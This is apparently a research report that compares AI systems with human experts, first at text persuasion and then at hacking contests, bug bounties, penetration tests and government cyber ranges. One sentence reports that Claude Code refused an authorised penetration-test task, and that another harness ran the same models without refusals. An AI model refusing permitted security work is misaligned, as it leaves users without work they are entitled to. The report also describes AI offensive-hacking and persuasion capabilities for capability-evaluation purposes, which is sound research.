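Coaching did not make the debaters faster. Before it, they averaged 54 words per reply with a delay of 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute. Afterward, they averaged 59 words in 110 seconds, or about 32 a minute. The AI averaged 294 words and began replying in less than a second, a difference in speed that advice about argument cannot close.

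### Holding AI to human length and speed

The second experiment therefore included a version of the AI that wrote about as much as a debater and took about as long to do it. Delaying the replies was easy. Controlling their length was harder, because models asked for messages of a certain length tended to overshoot or undershoot. The researchers solved this by resetting each model's target every day. If $\bar E$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar M_t$ the model's average so far, and $p_t$ the share of conversations already collected, the next day's target was

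$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar E-p_t\,\bar M_t}{1-p_t}$$

For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 61 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5 = 41 words. The method matches average length over the whole experiment, not the length of each message. The restricted AI ended up averaging 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

When the AI was restricted in how much and how fast it could write, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The unrestricted AI in the same experiment beat the restricted one by 4.2 points. Most of the AI's advantage over champions therefore came from writing more, writing faster, or both.

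The experiment can't separate the effect of message length from that of reply speed because it changed both together. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest whatever it contains, and someone who gets 294 words instantly may have no time to think of objections before the next message. Hackenburg and colleagues considered the second possibility and noted that opinions formed with little scrutiny usually fade sooner, whereas the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. Adding one version with long, slow messages and another with short, instant ones would have separated the two effects.

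The tie is also less even than it looks, because the debaters had help. By then they had done about 16 hours of paid research and around seven hours of practice, and had studied the AI's methods. The models were told to be brief, but nobody had tuned them to write good short messages. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the unrestricted AI by 6.0 points, while the restricted AI trailed it by 4.2. This suggests that the restricted AI may have been slightly better than the uncoached debaters, though it compares results from two experiments.

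### Counting factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text mattered because it carried more facts. Using software to count checkable claims, they found that the unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the remaining difference between AI and humans was not statistically significant.

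Listeners' ratings fit this account. When the AI was restricted, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much, and the AI came across as more human. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts, so the debaters don't seem to have lost by choosing the wrong style. The AI also didn't win by sounding more confident, which *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* gives as one explanation for Claude's lead over paid laypeople. The AI hedged less than the humans but also used fewer emphatic words, and its lead remained after adjusting for both.

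Yet the debaters' own numbers don't fit so neatly. If 1.6 extra claims per conversation amounted to a 54% increase, the returning debaters made about 3 claims before coaching and 4.6 after it. The restricted AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better. Going from 12 claims to 37 was worth 4.2 points to the AI, so on a logarithmic scale going from 4.6 to 12 should be worth about

$$4.2\times\frac{\ln(12/4.6)}{\ln(37/12)}\approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

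and the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by roughly that much. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the debaters did something well that a count of claims doesn't capture. They may have chosen better facts, or answered the listener's actual objection.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the same instruction to persuade with information against a plain request to persuade. In the first experiment, with 12,988 people, the instruction made little difference overall. It slightly raised the estimates for models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the share of people who took the chatbot's side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The instruction doesn't control how many claims a model makes, and a model might follow it by writing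 dull paragraphs. Still, the result means that adding information doesn't reliably make a model more persuasive.

In the same experiment, the newer chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas chatbots from 2024 and early 2025 had done no better. Conversations with a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video. As in the comparison with debaters, the more persuasive side also presented far more material. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, while the person typed only 68.

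Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and that listeners' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Some of the models were more accurate than the humans, and others were much less accurate. This fits research described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. A debater who stops to check a figure loses time and, if listeners can't tell the difference, is no more persuasive for it. Part of AI's advantage in volume might therefore come from asserting things that a careful person would leave out, though the more accurate models would have less of this advantage.

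### Is volume part of the skill?

On one reading of these results, AI is superhuman at persuasion by text, because it changed minds more than champion debaters did and producing relevant arguments instantly is part of being a good persuader. People don't discount a chess program's victory for examining more positions than a human can. Debaters themselves train to marshal evidence quickly, and judges don't mark them down for it.

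On the other description, AI matches experts in skill per message and exceeds them in volume. The analogy with chess is weaker than it seems, because a chess program's extra calculation helps it choose a better move, and each side still gets one move at a time. The AI persuader used its extra speed to write more. It wrote more than five times as many words as its restricted version, and its persuasive effect was about 40% larger. That looks more like steeply diminishing returns to quantity than a new level of argument, and a person who could type 300 words in a second might have done just as well.

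The first description is right about what happened. If the question is who changes more minds in a text conversation, AI won, regardless of method. Cunningham's definitions also support this description, since they are based only on results.

The second description matters more for the imitation ceiling. A model that only matched champions in the quality of each message could still beat them all by producing arguments faster. The win over elite debaters is therefore weak evidence that AI argues better than the best people, and the 0.0-point result is more relevant. That tie with coached champions, under one set of instructions, might reflect a ceiling, or it might only reflect how well these models performed in early 2026.

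Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a machine could win a debate with a strategy that humans couldn't follow, since humans decide who wins. The later models didn't need such a strategy. Their listeners could follow every argument, and the human debaters could have written many of them given enough time.

The advantage should therefore be largest in live text chat, where people have seconds to respond, and smaller for a one-page letter, a 30-second advertisement or a legal brief, where everyone has the same amount of space and a human team may have weeks to write. GPT-4 tied with the consultants on left-leaning messages when the texts were of equal length, but GPT-4 is too old for this to be much evidence about current models.

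### Where experts might do better

The website's rules may have widened the gap in speed. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for the listener's reply. A professional who works by text would keep a library of prepared answers and start drafting early. If the debaters had been able to do the same, they could have sent far longer messages with little delay. They might still not have fully matched the AI, because they would have had to choose the right passage and fit it to the conversation. But letting them work this way would test the effect of volume more realistically than slowing down the AI.

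A bigger limitation is that all the conversations were by text. Canvassers read faces and adjust their tone, and listeners may find it harder to brush off someone standing in front of them. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political messages persuaded only slightly better on video than in text, and skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Video is still not the same as meeting in person, and we don't know how an AI with a convincing voice would do, so moving beyond text could favor either side.

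The persuaders and listeners were also strangers. A doctor who texts a patient, or a friend who texts a friend about voting, starts with trust that no debater had in these experiments. AI's lead over strangers doesn't imply a lead over people the listener knows. Building relationships on purpose is also part of a good persuader's skill, and a single 14-minute chat leaves no time for it.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that professionals they didn't test, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, might have done better. Debaters train to impress judges who compare two speeches, rather than to persuade one person who disagrees, and canvassers did no better than selected laypeople. Top salespeople might be a harder test because their income depends on changing what individuals do. But the tournament searched more than a thousand ordinary people for the most persuasive,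 and the best of them still lost to AI by several points on average. To match AI, members of another profession would have to be considerably better than both the professionals tested and the best laypeople, and they would face the same limits on typing speed.

The website didn't say which partner was AI, but many listeners could probably guess, because no person writes 294 words in under a second. It isn't clear which side this helped. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, so AI's lead probably didn't come from passing as human.

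The listeners had agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls these experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because canvassers must first get people to listen, and people who volunteer for experiments may not hold their views strongly. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to canvass by text and got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or at most about one in 300 targeted voters.

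The low reply rate is good evidence that results from paid listeners don't carry over directly to an election. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is more persuasive than people, because voters ignore texts from human volunteers too, and the campaign's figures don't include a baseline group of voters who got messages from people. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and then fell short of their polls by about four points in key races. But AI-generated advertisements differ from conversations with AI, and too many other things affect a national election for this result to isolate the effect of either. A campaign could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning voters on the same list to a human or an AI texter, then comparing how many reply and how many change their minds.

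## AI hacking measured against competitors and professional testers

Hacking contests rank hundreds or thousands of entrants on the same puzzles, so a single event can show how an AI compares with a typical entrant, a strong one and the winner. In most of the contests below, AI systems easily beat the typical entrant but lost to the best human teams. Tests on real networks are rarer and involve far fewer people, but more closely resemble the work of attackers and professional testers.

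### The contests of 2025

In March 2025, Hack The Box, which runs an online platform for hacking practice, hosted a contest of 20 puzzles for human and AI teams. The best AI team came 20th, as Petrov and Volkov reported. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the puzzles. Entrants could solve all 20 on their own computers, which suited the AI systems of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

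Anthropic, whose model Claude was one of the eight AI entrants, notes that about 14% of the human teams solved the puzzle that every AI team missed. That is about 21 of the roughly 150 human teams, close to the number that finished ahead of the best AI. The best human teams' lead may therefore have come from a single puzzle, and the contest had no harder ones to test how much larger that lead could have been.

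Claude came 30th of 161 teams, but the researcher in charge had started it 32 minutes late, which lowered its rank among teams that solved the same number of puzzles. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd, ahead of the other AI teams, if it had started on time.

Claude's other results that year depended heavily on the difficulty of the contest:

| Contest in 2025 | Intended entrants | Claude's result |
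|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | High-school students, though anyone may enter | 297th of 10,460 teams; 32 of 41 challenges |
| Hack The Box | Hacking enthusiasts and AI teams | 30th of 161 teams; 19 of 20 challenges |
| Airbnb | Invited teams from technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams; 15 of 30 challenges |
| PlaidCTF | Expert teams | No challenges solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | Expert teams seeking a place in the DEF CON final | No challenges solved |

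In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th. Claude would have looked like an elite competitor if the contest had ended after an hour.

The two scores of zero are hard to interpret. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude tied with most of the field but finished far behind the winners. A zero shows that a system could not solve even the easiest puzzle in the time it had, but not how close the system came.

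Claude also competed in two college contests in which teams defend a network against human attackers. It placed 10th of 28 teams in the first and 6th of 9 in the second. Both ranks may overstate its ability, because the attackers went easier on Claude than on the human teams in the first contest, and Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras in the second.

Models have improved so much since early 2025 that all of these results are out of date, and Claude's scores of zero are almost no evidence of how a current model would do in the same contests.

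### From the whole field to the best team

In November 2025, Hack The Box ran a much larger contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. It had separate categories for human teams and teams using AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human teams with 120 AI teams, counting only those that attempted at least one challenge.

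| Part of the field | AI teams' solve rate divided by human teams' |
|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |
| Best team on each side | 0.89 (32 challenges against 36) |

The first and last rows come from the same contest, but someone could quote the first as proof that AI is far better than humans, or the last as proof that humans are still ahead.

The 3.2 also depends on how the results are averaged. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged these ratios. A few challenges that hardly anyone solves can dominate such an average. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, while 4% of AI teams and 0.5% of human teams solve another, the ratios are 2 and 8, and their average is 5. But across both challenges together, the AI teams'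 solve rate is only about 2.1 times the human teams'.

Teams that solved nothing raise the figure as well. Only 441 of the 958 human teams solved a challenge, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams. If the 3.2 counts every team that made an attempt, then leaving out those with no solves reduces it to

$$3.2\times\frac{441/958}{87/120}\approx 2.0$$

Among the teams with at least one solve, the overall rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. Leaving out the teams with no solves therefore cuts the AI teams' lead almost in half, even without narrowing the comparison to elite humans. A human team that solved nothing belongs in the baseline if it worked for three days, but not if it made a single guess and left.

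Comparing the best AI team with the best human team has the opposite problem. There were eight times as many human teams, so they were more likely to include an exceptional one, even if AI and human teams were equally good on average. At least one human team solved each of the three challenges that no AI team solved, which is better evidence of a real weakness in the AI teams.

Hack The Box concludes that humans still have the advantage in creativity, but one winning team is weak evidence for that. On the hard challenges overall, AI teams did about three times as well as human teams, down from almost four times on the medium ones. The company also describes elite AI and human teams as close to parity in coding and reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its original code). But the ratios it gives are 2.09 and 2.17, which would mean that AI teams solved challenges at about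 twice the human rate.

The company sells security training to employers, so it has a commercial interest in these interpretations. Its report advises employers to train junior staff in both security and AI, and to keep their best people. The commercial interest is a reason to treat the report's advice and explanations more cautiously, but not to doubt its counts of solved challenges.

People also supervised the AI teams, so NeuroGrid compared people using AI with people working without it. A supervisor could have helped a stuck agent, so the best AI might have solved fewer than 32 challenges on its own.

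The pattern was reversed for speed. Among the top 5%, AI teams' median solving time was about a quarter of the human teams'. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average. A few very slow AI teams could explain the difference, since they would raise a mean much more than a median.

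### Professional testers on a real network

Contest puzzles have known solutions, unlike the flaws professional testers look for. The closest comparison with professional work is a penetration test by Lin and colleagues, in which ten professionals and several AI systems searched a university network of about 8,000 machines for flaws. The more expensive version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4 and ahead of one with 90.0. The cheaper version outscored five of the ten professionals.

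ARTEMIS's second place overall depended on the scoring weights, because it ranked third for number of valid findings, second for severity and third for technical difficulty. The winner had done considerable preparation on the network before receiving the computer that everyone used for the test, so the winner's lead may overstate the difference in skill.

ARTEMIS beat nine of these ten people, but that doesn't show it would beat nine-tenths of the profession. The researchers found the ten through referrals and professional groups, and acknowledge that the sample is too small for a reliable statistical test. The ten-hour limit was also short, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. A longer test might favor people, because the best testers tended to follow up a discovery and work deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on.

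ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that no human reported, because the professionals gave up when their web browsers refused to open the server's page. Lin and colleagues later gave the cheaper version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once, so its main weakness was recognizing what to look for rather than carrying out the attack.

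How well the same AI model did against professional testers depended on the software it ran in. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored five professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and none inside a research system called CyAgent. Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS used some of the same Claude models without refusals.

This test used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Lin and colleagues expected many of the problems they saw to go away as models got better at using graphical interfaces.

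### Students and finalists

Second place in one hacking competition can be a less impressive result for an AI than 18th place in another. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran AI agents on the 17 challenges of a 24-hour university contest. The best agent earned 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100.

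Most of the best agent's opponents were beginners or close to it. Of the 41 contestants, out of 95, who took part in the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. The agent was also the best of 12 combinations of software and model, the worst of which scored only 300 points. But its result wasn't a fluke, because the next two combinations would have come third and fifth.

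The students in the study also had AI, through a chat assistant that gave them access to the same Claude models that ran the agents. Tang and colleagues conclude that the students were often the bottleneck, because they gave the assistant too little information or repeatedly asked it to solve the whole challenge. The agents chose their own next steps and could use tools directly. An inexperienced person working with AI can therefore do worse than the AI working alone.

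An experienced person may still improve an AI agent's results. After the contest, the developers of the best agent supervised it while it retried the five challenges it had failed. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest. This isn't a fair win, since the contest was over and the developers already knew where the agent had failed, but it does show that a few human interventions can help a capable system solve challenges it had failed.

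Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, was a much harder test. It drew more than 3,300 entrants from 88 countries in 2026, and only a small number reached the final in July. An autonomous "AI Hacker", developed by the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology with the contest's organizers, joined the final as a special guest (The Korea Times, 2026). It came 18th in the open division, according to the Korean outlet Newsway (유, 2026).

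유 relays the view that AI still can't match human strategy and judgment on complex problems. The same report says that skill at combining several AI models decided who won, so the leading human teams were using AI as well. The result shows that this AI entrant did worse than the best AI-assisted human teams, but not how those teams would have done against it without AI.

### First place on HackerOne

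The Israeli company Tenzai has tested AI hacking both in contests and on real systems. In early 2026 it entered an AI system in six hacking contests that had about 125,000 entrants between them. Tenzai said its system outperformed more than 99% of them. PLO's *AI của công ty này đã đánh bại 99% con người* reports that the system won none of the six contests, and Tenzai's chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, conceded that the best humans still had the advantage. Running the system in all six cost about $5,000.

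Later that year, Tenzai topped a different kind of ranking, HackerOne's leaderboard for the third quarter of 2026, according to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. Organizations use HackerOne to invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, and they pay for valid reports. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes the contest as a three-month race to find flaws in the networks of government agencies, banks, airlines and other businesses.

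Tenzai said it had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI (2026), a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable downloadable model at its release in June. The leading American companies had stronger models, so first place did not require the best AI available.

AI companies had already led HackerOne rankings at about the same time as human teams were beating AI in contests. XBOW (2025) says its system reached first place worldwide in August 2025, and HACKBOX (2026) claimed the top position for the last quarter of that year. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that AI overtook the best human hackers between March and September.

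This is probably because the two rankings reward different things. A contest has a limited set of puzzles, and the hardest ones separate the best teams from the rest. HackerOne has thousands of targets, and hackers build a reputation by reporting many flaws. TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* reports that XBOW reached the top of the US ranking after submitting more than 1,000 reports within a few months. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission. A person who spent those months finding one very obscure flaw would have ranked far lower.

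A high rank can also mean less than it seems to. The security company FireCompass ran its own AI system on HackerOne on a budget of $5,000 a month and came third among hackers testing the web applications of businesses on the US board. FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for April to June. Organizations had accepted 19 of the system's 150 reports. Another 58 described real flaws that someone else had already reported, and 18 were still under review. HackerOne resets its rankings every quarter and lets users filter them by country and by type of customer and target (FireCompass, 2026), so many companies can truthfully advertise a place near the top of one.

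Tenzai's result is still strong evidence that AI systems can find real flaws in working systems in large enough numbers to outrank every person on the platform. That matters to an organization that wants to fix as many flaws as possible. But the ranking can't show whether AI finds the flaws that only the best humans can find.

In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague said that AI finds familiar types of flaw at scale but is less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Sprague also expects routine findings to earn less. HackerOne's business was built on human researchers, so Sprague has a reason to stress what they add. But FireCompass's many duplicates, which are flaws that others had already found, are consistent with Sprague's view. Sprague would not predict how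 long the human advantage will last.

### Entrants who barely try

The contests above share a weakness that makes AI look better than it is. Many people register out of curiosity and do little or nothing. Suppose that a share $q$ of the registered teams never seriously compete, and that an AI beats a share $s$ of the rest. It then beats a share

$$q+(1-q)s$$

of the whole field. If half the teams are idle, an AI that beats exactly half of the real competitors can claim to have beaten 75% of entrants.

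In Cyber Apocalypse, a 2025 Hack The Box contest with nearly 18,000 human players, the best AI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th. The Decoder reports that this put it in the top 10% of all teams but only the top 21% of active ones, which implies that about half the teams were inactive. The headline result, that AI beat 90% of human teams, relied on counting the inactive teams.

The choice of which teams to count matters even more in NeuroGrid. The human team in 100th place was in the top 8% of the 1,337 registered human teams, but only in the top 23% of those that solved at least one challenge.

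Solving one challenge is also a weak sign of effort, because most contests include a few that beginners can solve in minutes. Organizers could instead count teams that kept working for some minimum time, though they would have to choose that minimum. A simpler improvement is to report how many teams finished ahead of the AI, since idle teams don't affect that number. If Tenzai's system beat exactly 99% of 125,000 entrants, about 1,250 did better, and that count is more useful for judging whether the system had reached the top.

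### One system against a team

Contests usually rank teams, while people tend to talk about AI as a single competitor. An AI that loses to a team of specialists might still be better than each of them alone, and beating the team would be more impressive than beating its best member.

The strongest teams can be very large collaborations. DEF CON's main contest is among the most prestigious in hacking, and 686 teams entered its 2026 qualifier for 12 places in the final. One finalist combined hackers from two Korean companies, another Korean group and a Finnish team, according to 서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026). The runner-up was also an alliance, between a hacking team and a university laboratory. An AI that lost to such a team would have lost to the combined knowledge of people who rarely work together on ordinary jobs.

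The AI side is rarely one agent making one attempt either. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once in the first Hack The Box contest. ARTEMIS ran up to eight helper processes in parallel. Tang and colleagues let each agent try a challenge up to three times. This isn't cheating, since a human team can also divide the work and try again, but "one AI against one team" describes these contests poorly.

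A comparison at equal cost would be clearer. If a team of four had worked ten hours each in the university contest, at the $60 an hour that a professional tester earns, their time would have cost $2,400, or at least 24 times what the best agent spent. By that measure, the agent performed extremely well for what it cost. But 24 times the budget might not have won it the contest. Claude solved just two more challenges in the last two days of the Airbnb contest, which suggests that extra time did little for the systems of 2025 once they had solved the challenges that were easy for them.

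Contest results also make it hard to identify the best individual hacker. Teams rarely publish who solved what, and a famous team may owe its rank to the breadth of its members' skills. To estimate how well the best individual performs, researchers would have to test people separately, as Lin and colleagues did with their ten professionals.

### Competitors who use AI

In 2025, organizers could still compare AI teams with a large field of people working mostly without AI. By 2026 that field was disappearing, especially among the top teams. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports on a Hack The Box contest in which 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had registered AI agents, though agents made up only 2.7% of all registered accounts. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before, but changes to the set of challenges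 may explain part of the increase.

The change was even clearer in picoCTF, the school-level contest where Claude came 297th in 2025. Kearns and colleagues, who work at the university that runs it, studied six years of results:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Points between 1st and 50th place | 1,500 | 0 |
| Hard challenges solved by teams in 6th to 50th place | 81% | 100% |
| Median time until someone first solved a hard challenge | About 40 minutes | 5 minutes |

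The top 50 teams all solved everything in 2026, so only speed separated them. Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools people used, but they consider AI the most plausible main cause. Such a sudden change is hard to explain otherwise. An AI's rank can therefore fall from one year to the next without the AI getting worse, because its human opponents have started using similar systems.

DEF CON's May qualifier penalized teams for solving challenges with AI alone, but its August final allowed AI without restriction, according to 이, in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. At the same event, AUTOCRYPT (2026) won a car-hacking contest against 83 teams with the help of several AI agents, solving everything in half the time allowed. Among bug hunters, 85% of respondents to a HackerOne survey that Zorz cites said they were actively building their AI skills.

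When an autonomous AI loses to a team that uses AI, the result doesn't show whether the team would have won unassisted. The team may consist of experts who could have won without AI, or of average hackers who are good at directing a better model than the one they beat. Beating AI-assisted experts is a harder test for an autonomous system than beating the same experts working alone. For a security team planning its defenses, AI-assisted humans are often the right baseline, since real attackers can use AI too.

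Anyone who wants to measure human hacking skill without AI help now has to exclude AI deliberately. An online contest can have a human-only category, but its organizers can't check whether entrants are using AI on a second computer. A supervised event with no outside connections would prevent this, but it would need new challenges and enough prize money to attract the best teams, who would have to give up tools they now use every day. Researchers could instead reuse human results from before 2023, but newer models may have been trained on published solutions to those challenges. Given these difficulties, it isn't surprising that many evaluators use a cyber range and an expert's estimate of how long the work would take a person, without having anyone take the test.

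## Hacking results with no human in the test

In many of the strongest hacking results of 2026, only AI systems attempted the task. Researchers then use one of two substitutes for a human competitor. The first is expert time, the number of hours a skilled person would need. The second is the human record, which is what experts have found and failed to find in a system they had the chance to examine.

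Expert time is measured on tasks that experts can do, so it can show that an AI matches experts or works faster. Comparing an AI's findings with the human record can include flaws that experts missed, so it might show an ability that experts lack. But people also miss flaws because they never looked for them.

### Rating tasks in expert hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, popularized a way of rating tasks by how long they take people. Researchers time experts on tasks of different lengths, let a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve such as

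$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the expert's time and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the length of task it completes half the time. If $h$ is 3 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80% of 45-minute tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks. A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for three hours. It may finish in minutes.

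Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied this method to hacking with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours with a limit of two million tokens. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Both models date from early 2026, so current horizons are probably much longer.

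Lyptus Research's recruitment notice for the study, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals paid work on tasks matched to their skills. The ratings should therefore be closer to the time a specialist needs than to the time needed by a general tester, who might take longer or never finish. The ten people were divided among several specialties, so probably only a few timed each task, and one unusually fast or slow expert could change a rating considerably.

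The horizon also depends on how much computing the model may use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the findings, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. That is about 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. Some of the rise may be luck, because the model retried the tasks it had failed but did not have to repeat those it had passed.

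A rating in hours can hide how many experts can do a task at all. Suppose ten experts try a task, three finish in two hours, and seven give up after a day. If researchers average only the finishers' times, they will rate it as a two-hour task, the same as one that all ten finish in two hours. An AI that completes it has outdone most of the experts, but the rating won't reflect that. If nobody finishes, researchers have to guess a time or drop the task. The method is therefore least useful for tasks beyond human ability, where an AI's success would be the best evidence of superhuman skill.

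Some evaluators sort tasks into difficulty levels instead. The security company Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones, but none rated Elite. If the levels reflect difficulty for people, the model's higher score on Hard challenges than on Medium ones suggests that different things are difficult for people and AI, though it could also be chance. The model's failure on Elite challenges shows a limit to its ability, but without human attempts it doesn't show that people would do better.

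### Twenty hours of work on The Last Ones

The best-known estimate of expert time in hacking is AISI's, which is that an expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to luck.

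Twenty hours sounds like one very hard problem, but it averages less than 40 minutes per step. A long task like this mainly tests whether a model can avoid getting stuck. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish the whole range 30% of the time:

$$0.963^{32}\approx 0.30$$

Raising that to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. A model could make this improvement without learning to do anything that an ordinary professional finds difficult. Another task might have the same 20-hour rating in expert time but consist of a single insight that takes most experts days and a few experts an hour.

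If an AI takes five hours to finish a task that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, it is four times as fast as an expert by that estimate. But the estimate assumes that an expert can finish the task, so the result can't show an ability that experts lack. If the real figure were 10 or 40 hours, the AI would be twice or eight times as fast, but experts could still do the task.

Speed can amount to a new ability when there is a deadline. If a security team usually finds and removes intruders within eight hours, an attacker who needs 20 hours will usually fail, while one with the same knowledge who needs five may succeed. The Last Ones can't test this because it has no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalize models for actions that would set off alarms. On a real network, rushing might also get an attacker noticed sooner.

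### A range without a planted route

AISI deliberately left a path for an attacker to find in *The Last Ones*, but not in its next major test, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and AISI told them nothing about how to do it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released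 in 2026 would succeed.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | – | – |

The times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve this range at least 78% of the time ($0.05^{1/12}\approx 0.78$). An American penetration tester earns $60 an hour, so the median run cost as much as 2.8 hours of a tester's work. The model would be cheaper than a tester who needed longer.

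Nobody has published how long a person would take to complete the range. Some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it.

The design review offers a weaker comparison. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal. The models found one that these experts had missed. But the reviewers were checking a design, while the models spent 15 hours attacking a running network, and the reviewers might also have succeeded if they had been asked to attack it.

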